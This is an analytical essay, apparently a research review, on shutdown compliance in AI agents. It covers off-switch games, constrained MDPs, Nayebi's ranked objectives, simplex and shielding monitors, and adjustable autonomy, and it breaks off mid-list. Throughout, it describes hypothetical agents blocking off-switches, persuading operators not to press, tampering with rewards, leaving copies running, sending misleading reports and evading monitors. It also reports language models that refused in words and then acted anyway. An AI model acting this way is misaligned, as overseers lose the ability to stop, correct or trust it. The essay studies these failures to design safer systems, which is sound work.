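Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each of whom sent the robot 30 noisy preferences, and compared four ways of estimating each person's taste. Three kept a range of possible curves and led to similar decisions. The fourth kept only the most likely curve, as an ordinary neural network might, and with it the robot never deferred. The simulation illustrates a result they had already proved, so it is not independent evidence about how real AI systems behave.

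It does show that a robot can be certain without being well informed. Thirty noisy comparisons are not enough to determine a person's preferences, but a robot that keeps only its best guess acts as if they were. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend models that keep track of their own uncertainty. This is sound advice for designers, but a robot using such a model has a reason to defer only while it is uncertain.

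### A robot that has finished learning

When the robot in the flight example is 60 per cent confident, waiting for a person who never errs is worth 4 more than acting. The advantage falls to 0.5 at 95 per cent, 0.1 at 99 per cent and zero when the robot is certain, so a robot that learns from every booking will lose its reason to wait.

The robot can lose its reason to defer without becoming certain. Suppose it has read everything the person has written and still gives the booking a 10 per cent chance of being bad. It can also predict what the person will say, so it would learn nothing from their answer. Acting is worth 8. Waiting is also worth 8 if the robot predicts that the person will approve, but 0 if it predicts that they will press the switch. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch in exactly the cases where the person would use it. The reference site Arbital named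 this the problem of fully updated deference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a robot that knows what people want may need an off-switch, because the person may know something about the world that the robot does not. Garber and colleagues' results apply to this case, and they support deference only while what the person alone knows outweighs what the robot alone knows.

The more serious worry is that the robot is confident and wrong. Neth's second objection is that even a robot that values learning may not learn people's actual preferences. Suppose the travel robot assumes that people care only about price and journey time, while its user also wants a stopover in the city where their sister lives. After hundreds of bookings, the robot may be sure of a balance between price and time that fits the data best but is wrong. More data will make it more confident without adding the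 stopover to its model. The user will want to press the switch, and the robot will treat the press as an error.

Dual controllers also stop probing. Once Rantzer's controller has enough data, it switches to certainty equivalence and treats its estimate as correct. This is safer for a heater than for the robot in the off-switch game. The engineer chose the heater's target of 10 degrees, so the controller has to learn only how the dial works. If it has the gain wrong, the thermometer shows the error in the next batch. The robot doesn't know its target. It can check its estimate against the person's behaviour only by assuming how behaviour reveals preferences, and that assumption may be wrong.

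Engineers can partly deal with plants that change over time by having the controller allow for drift. Its uncertainty about the dial's gain then grows back between batches, which gives it a reason to probe again. A robot that expected people's preferences to change would likewise keep some reason to ask. If its confidence fell from 99 to 95 per cent between bookings, it would again wait for anyone who erred less than 5 per cent of the time. But it would wait only as often as the expected drift made worthwhile, and only if it could not find out more easily by watching.

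## Can shutdown compliance be written as a constraint?

A robot that defers in order to learn loses its reason to defer once it has finished learning. A designer could instead forbid the robot to interfere with its shutdown button, whatever it knows, and let it pursue its task within that limit. Operations researchers, who study decisions such as how to run a queue or a network, have a standard model for problems of this kind, the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP).

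### A reward with limits attached

Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller optimises one objective and keeps the others within limits. Written with a reward, its problem is to

maximise E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ cᵢ(s, a)] ≤ dᵢ for every i

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, cᵢ is one of the costs, dᵢ is the limit on that cost, and E[Σ …] is the expected total over all steps. Some versions use long-run averages instead of totals.

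An agent in an ordinary MDP never needs to choose at random, but it may need to when a limit is added. In the heated room, the best policy heats whenever the room is cold, so the heater runs one hour in ten. Suppose the electricity supply allows only one hour in twenty on average. A deterministic rule based only on the room's current state can meet this limit only by leaving the room cold permanently, for a reward of 0. Heating a cold room with probability 1/11 uses exactly the allowance and keeps the room warm 45 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 1.3.

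Constrained problems can be solved optimally with little randomness. With one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. *Lagrangian Index Policy for Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (2024) describes this result as well known. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the more general result that, with *M* constraints, some optimal policy uses at most *M* more actions than a policy without randomness would.

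### The price of blocking

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn each limit into a price. The price, λ, is called a Lagrange multiplier, and the agent maximises

E[Σ r] − λ(E[Σ c] − d)

This is an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that, under suitable conditions, the two problems have the same best value. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that any existing method for training a policy can then work with the new reward.

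In the button example, leaving the button alone is worth 6 and blocking it is worth 9, so an agent that blocks with probability *p* earns 6 + 3*p* on average. If the designer caps *p* at 0.05, the best policy blocks 5 per cent of the time and earns 6.15 on average. The penalty for blocking that corresponds to this cap is 3. With a lower penalty the agent always blocks, and with a higher one it never does. With a penalty of exactly 3 it is indifferent, so no fixed penalty makes it block 5 per cent of the time.

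Trainers therefore adjust the penalty during training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a primal-dual algorithm, which updates the policy and the penalty together. In a simple version, the penalty starts at 0 and changes after each training round by the agent's blocking rate minus the cap. An agent that always blocks raises the penalty by 0.95 a round, to 3.8 after four rounds. It then stops blocking, and the penalty falls by 0.05 a round until it drops below 3. The agent then blocks for one round and the cycle repeats, with one blocking round in every 20. The average meets the cap, but whenever the developer stops training, the resulting agent either always blocks or never does.

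An adjustable penalty does solve one problem with a fixed one. The agent with a fixed penalty for blocking did not block the button until it met a task worth 100. Blocking gains 39 on that task, so the penalty has to exceed 39 to prevent it. Training would set a large enough penalty automatically, but only if it included tasks of that value.

### What a 5 per cent allowance buys

A cap on the average lets the agent concentrate its blocking on the tasks where it would lose most from a press. Suppose 95 per cent of its tasks are worth 10 and 5 per cent are worth 100. Blocking gains 3 on a small task and 39 on a large one, so the best policy under the cap is to block on every large task and no small ones. The large tasks may well be the ones on which people most need the button.

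A cap on the average can also lead an agent to abandon its original plan if it solves the problem again partway through. The agent may plan to block for certain once a large task arrives, but if it solved the problem again at that point with the same 5 per cent cap, it would block only one time in 20. This doesn't happen in ordinary MDPs because, by Bellman's principle of optimality, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that breaks the principle, and that limits on each individual history avoid this.

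A cap of zero avoids both difficulties. A cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is (almost) always zero, so the agent never blocks and has no allowance to save for a large task. The agent earns 6, and the designer loses only the 3 that blocking would have added.

### Actions missing from the list

The cap of zero applies only to blocking, because the designer attached a cost only to that action. Suppose the agent can also talk the operator out of pressing, which lowers the chance of a press to 0.1 and reduces the agent's reward by 0.5. The expected reward from talking is 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5. Talking has a cost of zero under the constraint, so the agent talks the operator out of pressing.

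If the designer adds talking to the list of forbidden actions, the agent will choose the best action that is not on it. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes this problem for agents with absolute duties. Such an agent would prefer that nobody pressed the shutdown button, but would recognise duties not to interfere with a press and to comply with one. It would still have a motive to find loopholes, so developers would have to specify the duties precisely and train the agent adequately to follow them. *Absolutist AI* concludes that this reduces corrigibility to the more general problem of alignment.

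A network controller with a limit on delay doesn't have this problem, because the limit applies to an outcome that engineers can measure. A late packet counts as late whatever the controller did to it. A designer might try to define shutdown compliance by its outcome too, by requiring that the agent end up switched off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a definition of this kind and acknowledges that it lets an agent resist for a while, and improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

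*Human Control* models shutdown as a chain, which shows where this difficulty arises. The agent makes a first decision, the person gives an instruction, the agent decides whether to obey, and the system then shuts down or keeps running. A cap on disobedience applies only to the agent's second decision, but the agent can use its first to persuade the operator not to order a shutdown.

### How often would people have pressed?

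A constraint on influence has to cover the effect of the first decision on the person. One way to write it is

|Pr(press | what the agent does) − g| ≤ δ

where *g* is how often people would have pressed without the agent's interference, and δ is a small tolerance. With *g* = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the constraint rules out blocking, which lowers the probability to 0, and talking, which lowers it to 0.1. It does so without a list of methods.

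However, the constraint needs a value for *g*, because a press rate of 0.1 could mean that the agent has misled its operator or that the operator has good reason to trust it. In Thornley's setting, *g* has a natural value, the probability of a press if the agent chooses Leave, because the available actions change only the chance of a press. In ordinary work, *g* has no such natural value, because almost everything an agent does affects how much people want to stop it.

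One candidate for *g* is the press rate if the agent did nothing. But people might switch off an idle agent 70 per cent of the time because it is useless. A useful agent that brought the rate down to 40 per cent would then break the constraint, and could satisfy it only by alarming people into pressing the button more often.

Suppose instead that *g* is the rate during normal work, 0.4, and the agent finds a serious fault in its own output. An honest report might raise the chance of a press to 0.8, which also breaks the constraint. To allow the report but forbid the misleading talk, the designer needs a baseline, such as how often a well-informed operator would press. Choosing that baseline means judging which kinds of influence are legitimate, and the mathematics of constrained MDPs takes that judgement as an input.

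### Thornley's conditions, one at a time

| Thornley's condition | Form in a constrained MDP | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down when people press the button | A cost for running after a press, with a limit of 0 | A way to tell whether anything is still running |
| Do not try to prevent or cause a press | A limit on the change in the chance of a press | A baseline |
| Otherwise pursue goals competently | The reward | A reward that describes the task |

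A constraint can express the first condition almost completely. The cost should depend on whether the system is still running, since an agent could obey the instruction and leave a copy working elsewhere. For this reason, *Human Control* separates the decision to obey from the shutdown, and counts the system as shut down only if its subagents are too. The limit on the cost has to be zero, because a limit of 5 per cent would let the agent ignore some presses.

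Even with a good baseline, a constraint can only partly express the second condition, because that condition concerns what the agent *tries* to do. If the constraint uses the true probability that the button is pressed, an agent that tries to jam the button and fails does not violate the constraint. If it uses the agent's own estimate of that probability, the failed attempt violates the constraint, but interference that the agent did not foresee does not.

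The third condition belongs in the objective, and the constrained MDP fits well here. But a badly chosen baseline might result in limits that forbid honest reports and good work, which would leave few useful policies.

### Nayebi's impossibility result

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward of a certain kind can produce corrigibility. His five criteria follow the five features that Soares and colleagues wanted in an agent with a shutdown button, from stopping after a press to otherwise pursuing its ordinary task. He considers agents that maximise the discounted sum of one reward, meaning that each further step into the future counts for less by a factor γ. He makes three assumptions:

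1. Shutting down leads to a permanent state with a reward of 0.
2. The agent can tamper with its reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary one.
3. There are catastrophic states in which every action still earns a positive reward, because the reward misses whatever makes them catastrophic.

He concludes that no single reward can then meet all five criteria in every environment of this kind. Suppose the largest ordinary reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. Ordinary work is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. If tampering raises every later reward to 2.5, then tampering in a catastrophic state is worth at least 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, plus a positive reward for the step itself. Shutting down is worth at most 1. The agent therefore tampers with its reward and keeps running, even if people have asked it to stop.

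The result depends heavily on the third assumption. This assumption rules out penalizing the agent for carrying on after a press, since the penalty would make some actions in a catastrophic state worth less than zero. The result therefore shows a danger of rewards that describe catastrophes wrongly, but we can conclude little from it about rewards in general.

### Five objectives in strict order

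Nayebi's alternative scores the agent on five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. **Deference.** The agent gains 1 if it proposes an action and waits for approval, and loses 1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses up to 1 for changing whether the off-switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gains 1 if everything it tells people is true, and loses 1 otherwise.
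4. **Caution.** It loses up to 1 for changing what it or others could still achieve, measured over a varied set of side goals.
5. **The task.** It gains or loses up to a fixed amount *B*.

He takes a weighted sum of these scores, with gaps between the weights large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of safety. If *B* is 10 and a side effect of 0.1 on the fourth objective has to outweigh any task reward, weights of 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy his conditions. He proves that, in a single round of the off-switch game, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working and tells the truth.

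The scheme avoids the impossibility result because it breaks the third assumption, not because it has several rewards, since their weighted sum is still a single number for each step. With the weights above, an agent that acts without approval scores at most −313 + 202 + 10 = −101, even in a catastrophic state.

The proof assumes that the task reward is bounded, that waiting is always possible, and that the agent's messages come from a language in which each sentence is definitely true or false. In the multi-round version, any agents that the agent creates inherit its five objectives. The proof shows that the agent is corrigible but doesn't guarantee that people benefit, and Nayebi shows that a corrigible policy can leave them worse off. To guarantee a benefit, he adds an overseer who refuses whenever refusal has the higher expected value, and assumes that an immediate shutdown does no harm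 on average. He also says that the scheme is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

The second objective also needs a baseline, and Nayebi changed his. The 2025 preprint compares the switch after the agent's action with the switch as it is now. The published 2026 version compares it with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for one step while everyone else carried on. Suppose the battery in a wireless stop button is about to run out. Under the first baseline, the agent has a reason to replace it, since otherwise the switch changes from working to broken. Under the second, replacing it counts as interference, because the switch would have failed without the agent. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair its button, so the newer baseline gives the wrong result here. But the older one would penalize the agent for failures it did not cause.

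### Is a ranking a constraint under another name?

In the preprint, Nayebi says that the higher objectives "impose hard constraints" on the agent, which is nearly right. Ranking objectives means solving a series of constrained problems. The agent finds the best attainable score for deference, then the best score for switch access among the policies that attain it, and so on down to the task. If the designer of the button example ranks not blocking above the task, the agent never blocks and earns 6, as it does under a cap of zero. Nayebi's weight gaps act as a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain from the task.

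Unlike a ranking, a constraint can include a tolerance. Suppose one plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of disabling the switch by accident and earns 10, while another has a 0.09 per cent chance and earns nothing. An agent with a limit of 1 per cent would choose the first plan, and one with a limit of exactly zero could choose neither. An agent that ranks the switch above the task has to choose the second, however small the gain in safety. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else and so refuses to drive to fetch coffee, since any drive might kill someone. They consider "shut down when told" a better candidate for strict priority because the instruction is clear, provided that something else can take over safely, as a pilot does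 when the autopilot is switched off.

Benavoli and colleagues also show why a fixed bonus for compliance fails. If each task is worth 10, the bonus has to exceed 10 to stop an agent evading shutdown for one task, 30 for three tasks and 1,000 for a hundred. An infinite bonus would cover every case, but infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the agent could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one. A true ranking compares compliance first and uses the task only to break ties. They leave open how to build such a ranking into a real system.

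Nayebi's weights are finite, so his approach has the same difficulty in long tasks. His multi-round guarantee requires every safety margin to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and *M* is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest weighted task reward. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of *M*, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two steps away at less than 1/81 of the same reward now, which makes it useless for most long projects. Thornley's Third Theorem shows a similar conflict between patience and staying under control.

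A ranking also has the problem of unlisted actions. Benavoli and colleagues' model takes the person's instruction as fixed, and the agent only decides whether to follow it. If the agent has talked the operator out of pressing the button, the operator tells it to carry on, and it complies perfectly by doing so, for a value of 8.5 instead of 6. Nayebi's truthfulness objective would stop the agent lying to the operator, and he expects the caution objective to block statements that are true but mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. One measure he suggests for caution is whether people *could* still switch the agent off, but an operator who has heard only the reassuring facts still could, so this measure would miss that kind of persuasion.

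## Can a trusted backup controller make the agent's motives irrelevant?

A constraint or ranking inside an agent's objective protects people only if training produces an agent that follows it. Control engineers avoid this assumption with the simplex architecture, in which an untrusted high-performance controller normally runs the system and a monitor switches to a verified backup controller while the backup can still prevent an accident. Engineers call this family of designs runtime assurance because safety depends on checks during operation rather than on proofs about the main controller.

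### One simple part that has to work

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the reasoning in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Foo's course slides of the same title, Sha's model of software reliability puts the chance that a program runs for a given period without failing at e^(−C/E), where *C* is the program's complexity and *E* is the effort spent developing it.

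A program with a complexity of 1 and 10 units of effort has a 0.90 chance of working correctly. If three teams split that effort to write a version each, each version would have a 0.74 chance, and a majority vote would be right with probability 0.83, even if the versions failed independently. A backup with a tenth of the complexity and 5 units of effort has a 0.98 chance. The backup does less than the full program, so it helps only if it covers the functions that matter for safety and takes over in time.

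Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of sorting a list when engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and a verified routine checks the result. If the order is wrong or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program. Sha also describes a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify a patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

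### When the backup must take over

Unlike a sorting program, a vehicle that has hit a wall cannot start again after its mistake, so engineers list the limits that the system must respect, such as a maximum engine speed, and call the states within them admissible. Foo explains that switching to the backup at the edge of the admissible states would be too late, because a car that brakes immediately before a wall will still hit it. The switch has to happen inside a smaller set of states, the recovery region. From any state in this region, the backup can keep the system admissible and bring it back to its set-point.

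Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle. The backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed *v*, or 10 metres in this case. But the monitor checks only every 0.5 seconds, and the main controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² between checks. In the worst case, the vehicle travels 5.25 metres before the next check and reaches 11 m/s, from which it needs another 12.1 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup if the obstacle is less than about 17.4 metres away.

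If the monitor can see the next command and the main controller must follow it for half a second, the monitor can wait longer.

| Command for the next 0.5 s | Speed afterwards | Distance covered | Distance to stop | Room needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 11 m/s | 5.25 m | 12.1 m | 17.35 m |
| Hold speed | 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| Slow at 2 m/s² | 9 m/s | 4.75 m | 8.1 m | 12.85 m |

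Under Sha's rule for the simplex architecture, the monitor rejects any command that might take the system out of the recovery region and allows all others, even if nobody can tell whether they are good.

The rule depends on accurate figures for the check interval and the braking force. With a check every 2 seconds, the vehicle would need 43.6 metres. If ice halved the braking force and the monitor did not allow for it, a vehicle that started braking 17.4 metres away would hit the obstacle at about 3.6 m/s.

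Most machines have more variables than speed and distance, so engineers find the recovery region with a Lyapunov function. This function measures how far the system is from its set-point, and it falls steadily while the backup is in control. The states where the function is below a chosen level form an ellipsoid, and a system that starts inside it stays inside under the backup's control. Software can find the largest ellipsoid that fits within the admissible states. For chemical processes, which often lack a precise model, engineers may have to map the region by experiment.

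Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new on the 777, while its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aeroplane should stay in states from which the secondary controller could take over.

### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the same idea to agents that learn. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces a learning agent's action when it would break a formal safety rule. In their main example, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank cheaply by opening and closing a valve. The tank holds 100 litres. They build the shield in five steps:

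1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. For example, G(level < 100) means that the level is below 100 litres at every step. The tank must also never run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to limit wear.
2. A program turns the rule into an automaton, a set of states and moves in which any breach leads to an error state.
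3. The designer describes roughly how the tank behaves. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out.
4. The program combines the two into a game. The environment chooses any flow that the description allows, and the agent chooses the valve setting. A state is winning if some way of working the valve keeps the rule whatever the environment does.
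5. In each state, the shield permits the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

The resulting shield never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve could add 6 litres in three seconds with no outflow, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. The program derived the 93-litre limit from the rule and the description. The winning states are the tank's recovery region.

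The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions at each step, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if necessary. In the second case, the agent doesn't need to know that it has a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the description could then force a breach.

### What a shield does to learning

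From the agent's point of view, the tank and the shield together form an MDP with fewer actions. Any method that converges on the best policy in ordinary MDPs therefore converges on the best safe policy here. The shield also works from the first step of training, whereas a constraint inside the learning objective takes effect only as the agent learns.

In four simulated tasks, the agents with shields did at least as well as those without, and in most tasks they learned faster. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while one without was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield did not change the score, but it made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. The agents with shields learned faster partly because, when a shield replaces an action, the agent can learn about both the action it chose and the one that took place.

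When the shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what reward to record for the action that the agent chose, as with the warehouse robot carried in from the rain. One option is a penalty. In the larger of two grid worlds, agents that received penalties settled on a worse route than the best agent without them. The other option is to credit the chosen action with the reward that the replacement earned. In the button example, "block" would then be worth 6, the same as leaving the button alone, so the agent would never learn to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield always replaces the action, but the shield then has to stay in place after training. Even penalties do not guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.

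### Why motives drop out

Sha's guarantee does not depend on any assumptions about the main controller. The vehicle stops short of the obstacle whether the controller has a bug, is a badly trained neural network, or is an agent that would earn a reward for hitting the obstacle. This is the closest engineering precedent to what AI safety researchers need, because it works without anyone having to find out the agent's motives.

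A trusted backup also works when the agent knows the rule. An agent can get around a spending limit by splitting a payment, because the limit is only a stand-in for harm. But an agent that knows about the 17.4-metre limit can drive right up to it without doing damage, because the vehicle can still stop from there. If the agent loses reward whenever the backup takes over, it has a reason to stay inside the recovery region, which is where the designers want it.

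This holds only if the agent cannot reach the monitor or the backup. Sha lists three properties engineers must verify. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one, the simple one must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the engineers have assumed. The first property is the independence that safety standards require, and against an agent it would also have to cover deliberate interference.

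Designers could apply a shield directly to the shutdown problem by enforcing the rule G(press → X off), which means that whenever someone presses the button, the system is off at the next step. In the game, the environment may press the button at any time, so the shield has to keep the system in states where a press would work. It would stop the agent from blocking the button and, provided that the designer's description of the system included copies, from starting a copy that the button did not control. Unlike a constraint on the agent's influence, the shield would not require an estimate of how often people would normally press the button.

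The shield would still permit the reassuring progress report, because the button would still work after the report. The shield therefore covers Thornley's first condition but only the part of his second that concerns whether the button works. A shield that interferes as little as possible is compatible with his third condition, competence at the task.

### Tanks, vehicles and software

The guarantees for the tank and the vehicle rely on a model of the system, a formal description of harm and a backup that works, all of which are lacking for software agents.

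Two ranges of flow were enough to describe the tank, but a description for an agent that works on a company's computers would have to cover files, accounts, other programs and the people who read its messages. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model. In their game, any state in which the environment departs from the description counts as a win for the agent's side, so the shield gives no protection in those states.

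Harm is also harder to define. A sensor can detect that a tank is about to overflow, but not that an email will mislead a customer.

The usual fallback for software is to halt it, which may be wrong halfway through a job. A shield can avoid this problem by controlling which jobs start. In the tank example, the valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens, so the shield keeps it closed when three seconds would be too long. Similarly, a shield could stop an agent from starting a database transfer that it might not have time to finish.

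Some software has a recovery region that is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent deletes old records, a verified routine can restore 50 a minute, and the overseers want everything back within ten minutes of a stop. The recovery region is then every state with at most 500 unrestored records. If the agent can delete 100 records between checks, the monitor must step in once more than 400 are unrestored. But no routine can recall an email that someone has read or a payment that a thief has withdrawn, so a monitor has to judge such actions before they happen.

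Using a backup controller for safety would limit a software agent's usefulness more than a physical system's. Foo notes that a backup for a physical system can usually recover from more states than the advanced controller enters, so it rarely interferes. For a software agent, a strict monitor would block many useful actions, such as sending a message or signing a contract, because they are hard to undo.

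### Putting the person into the model

Bajcsy and Fisac's (2024) *Human-AI Safety* argues for joining AI safety with control theory because each has something the other lacks. Control theorists have safety filters, such as monitors and shields, which change an action as little as possible when it could lead to trouble later. A filter can work out that a car accelerating towards stopped traffic may soon be unable to stop, even though the car has broken no rule yet. However, control theorists model people crudely, often assuming the worst about everyone, which makes the machine overcautious.

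AI developers have the opposite problem. Their models can predict what people will say and do in context, but their monitors mostly flag bad inputs without predicting where an exchange is heading or determining what to do instead. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help heating food. "Take a bowl" sounds harmless, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that predicted this would change the advice to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

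Bajcsy and Fisac describe the exchange as a game in which the person's reactions take the place of the water flows in the tank. They treat people's values as the objective and people's critical needs as constraints that must always hold, for any conceivable reaction. This would extend the method to harm that comes about through a person's reactions, such as their response to a reassuring progress report. But the method would still need a rule for telling misleading reports from honest ones.

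Taken literally, "any conceivable reaction" would leave the chatbot with little to say, because a child can misuse even a microwave-safe bowl. Bajcsy and Fisac instead want "appropriate pessimism", and they call building it into models learned from data an open challenge. The source of the model also matters. The AI's internal state is its own picture of the exchange, including what the person believes, so a filter that relied on it would share the agent's mistakes. Sha's requirement about corruption is meant to prevent this. The game also treats the person as someone to protect, not as someone with the authority to stop the machine, so it does not replace the shutdown rule.

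### Adaptations to neural networks and language models

The adaptations work best on physical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition. They run the network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one chip, so that an attack on the network's software should not reach the backup. They tested the design on a small rover and on a pendulum that the controller has to keep upright, and found that the backup prevented failures caused by the network. For the pendulum, they calculated the recovery region with a Lyapunov function. For the rover, they set limits by hand, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. They recommend setting limits by hand where it is hard to write equations that cover every unsafe situation.

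In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose an agenda in which foundation models (large general-purpose models such as language models) are used in vehicles, drones and robots but do not control them directly. A model would turn camera images into an explicit description of objects and their relations, other components would reason about that description, and a simplex layer would guard the result. They acknowledge that such descriptions are often incomplete in open surroundings and that formal verification of large models faces severe problems of scale and specification.

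For agents that act only through software, the evidence is thinner. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven language models access to files and a programming tool and set them four tasks. When the task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun", four of the models refused in words and then used the tools anyway. Any tool use counted as a failure, even reading the file, but in one recorded run the agent went on to write code that would remove the record. Each model attempted this task once, and all seven date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

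Yu and colleagues propose a layer that compares each action with what the agent has said, tracks the real state of the task, and aborts the run if something is wrong. They tested only whether the layer detects unsafe actions, by replaying recorded runs, and it flagged every unsafe action before the action took effect. This is weak evidence because the detector reused the rules of the program that had scored the runs. An abort before the first change does no damage. But the layer would also abort agents that repeat the same step without making progress, and these agents might already have rewritten half a file. Yu and colleagues do not discuss what state the abort would leave behind.

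Bensalem, Dong and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt in a May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They write that shielding requires knowledge of how actions lead to danger, and that the environments of language-model agents "structurally violate" this assumption. They also argue that no single check can be enough, because the information it needs arrives at different times. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. A check of the plan can confirm that it respects rest hours, but only a later check of the building can find that one room is closed for a medical procedure, and only a check during movement can prevent a collision.

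They therefore propose three layers, each with some probability of working. If each layer works 95 per cent of the time, the whole system is safe at least 0.95 × 3 − 2 = 85 per cent of the time, however the failures overlap. A 99 per cent guarantee would require the layers to average about 99.7 per cent. Bensalem and colleagues concede that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities properly for language-model agents, partly because each step of a run depends on the steps before it. Any estimates would also become invalid whenever a developer updated the model. The guarantee covers only safety, so a layer that blocked every action would satisfy it.

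These designs often fall back on a person. This is often sensible, but the person is not a verified controller. When the care robot's surroundings no longer match its assumptions, it restricts its plan or a human takes over. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) likewise accept "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as correct answers in *ADMITBench*, a framework for testing language models that advise operators of industrial plants, when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. They borrow the separation between an untrusted proposer and an independent judge from the simplex architecture, but say that their framework does not inherit the architecture's formal guarantees.

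## What had adjustable-autonomy research already worked out?

A designer whose system refers doubtful cases to a person must decide which cases to refer, how long the system should wait, and what it should do if nobody answers. Engineers have classified such arrangements since the 1970s. Around 2000, AI researchers were building agents that could switch between these arrangements while running, handing decisions to people and taking them back as circumstances changed, an ability they called adjustable autonomy.

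### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways for an operator and a computer to share control of underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Their ten levels of automation describe the design options. Later writers usually shorten the original three-page table to something like this:

1. The person does everything.
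2. The computer lists the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

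The robot in the off-switch game is at level 5 when it waits for the person, and at level 7 or above when it books the flight at once. The game has no equivalent of level 6, at which a machine goes ahead unless the person objects. A dead-man's switch does the opposite, stopping the machine when the person does nothing.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that one scale was not enough, because a machine can automate some parts of a task and leave others to people. They divided the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An operator might approve every action an agent takes, which is level 5 for the third stage, while the agent gathers and analyses all the information the operator relies on. The agent that wrote a reassuring progress report took advantage of this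 reliance.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes the middle levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, so that they understand the situation better when they have to step in. Critics mainly object that such scales treat work as a fixed quantity to divide between person and machine. Automating a task changes the person's remaining work, because they now have to watch the machine and coordinate with it. Critics would rather have designers work out how the person and machine will depend on each other than choose a level on a scale.

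The scale also doesn't specify who sets the level. Sheridan and Verplank were describing choices for a designer, and a machine built for level 5 stays there, but an agent that can move itself to level 7 needs a rule for when to do so.

### Electric Elves

In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California gave its members agents with such a rule. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, called Electric Elves. Each person had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, that rescheduled meetings, offered its user as a presenter and ordered lunch. Ten people used the system heavily from June to December, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings.

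The hardest thing for Friday to judge was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. It could often tell where the user was, but not what they intended. It could ask, but the user might not reply, and everyone else would be kept waiting in the meantime.

The first version learned its rules from users' answers. It built two decision trees, which are chains of simple tests learned from examples. One predicted what the user would want done, and the other whether the user would want Friday to decide alone. If the second tree indicated that Friday should ask, Friday waited for an answer indefinitely. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. The results included these failures:

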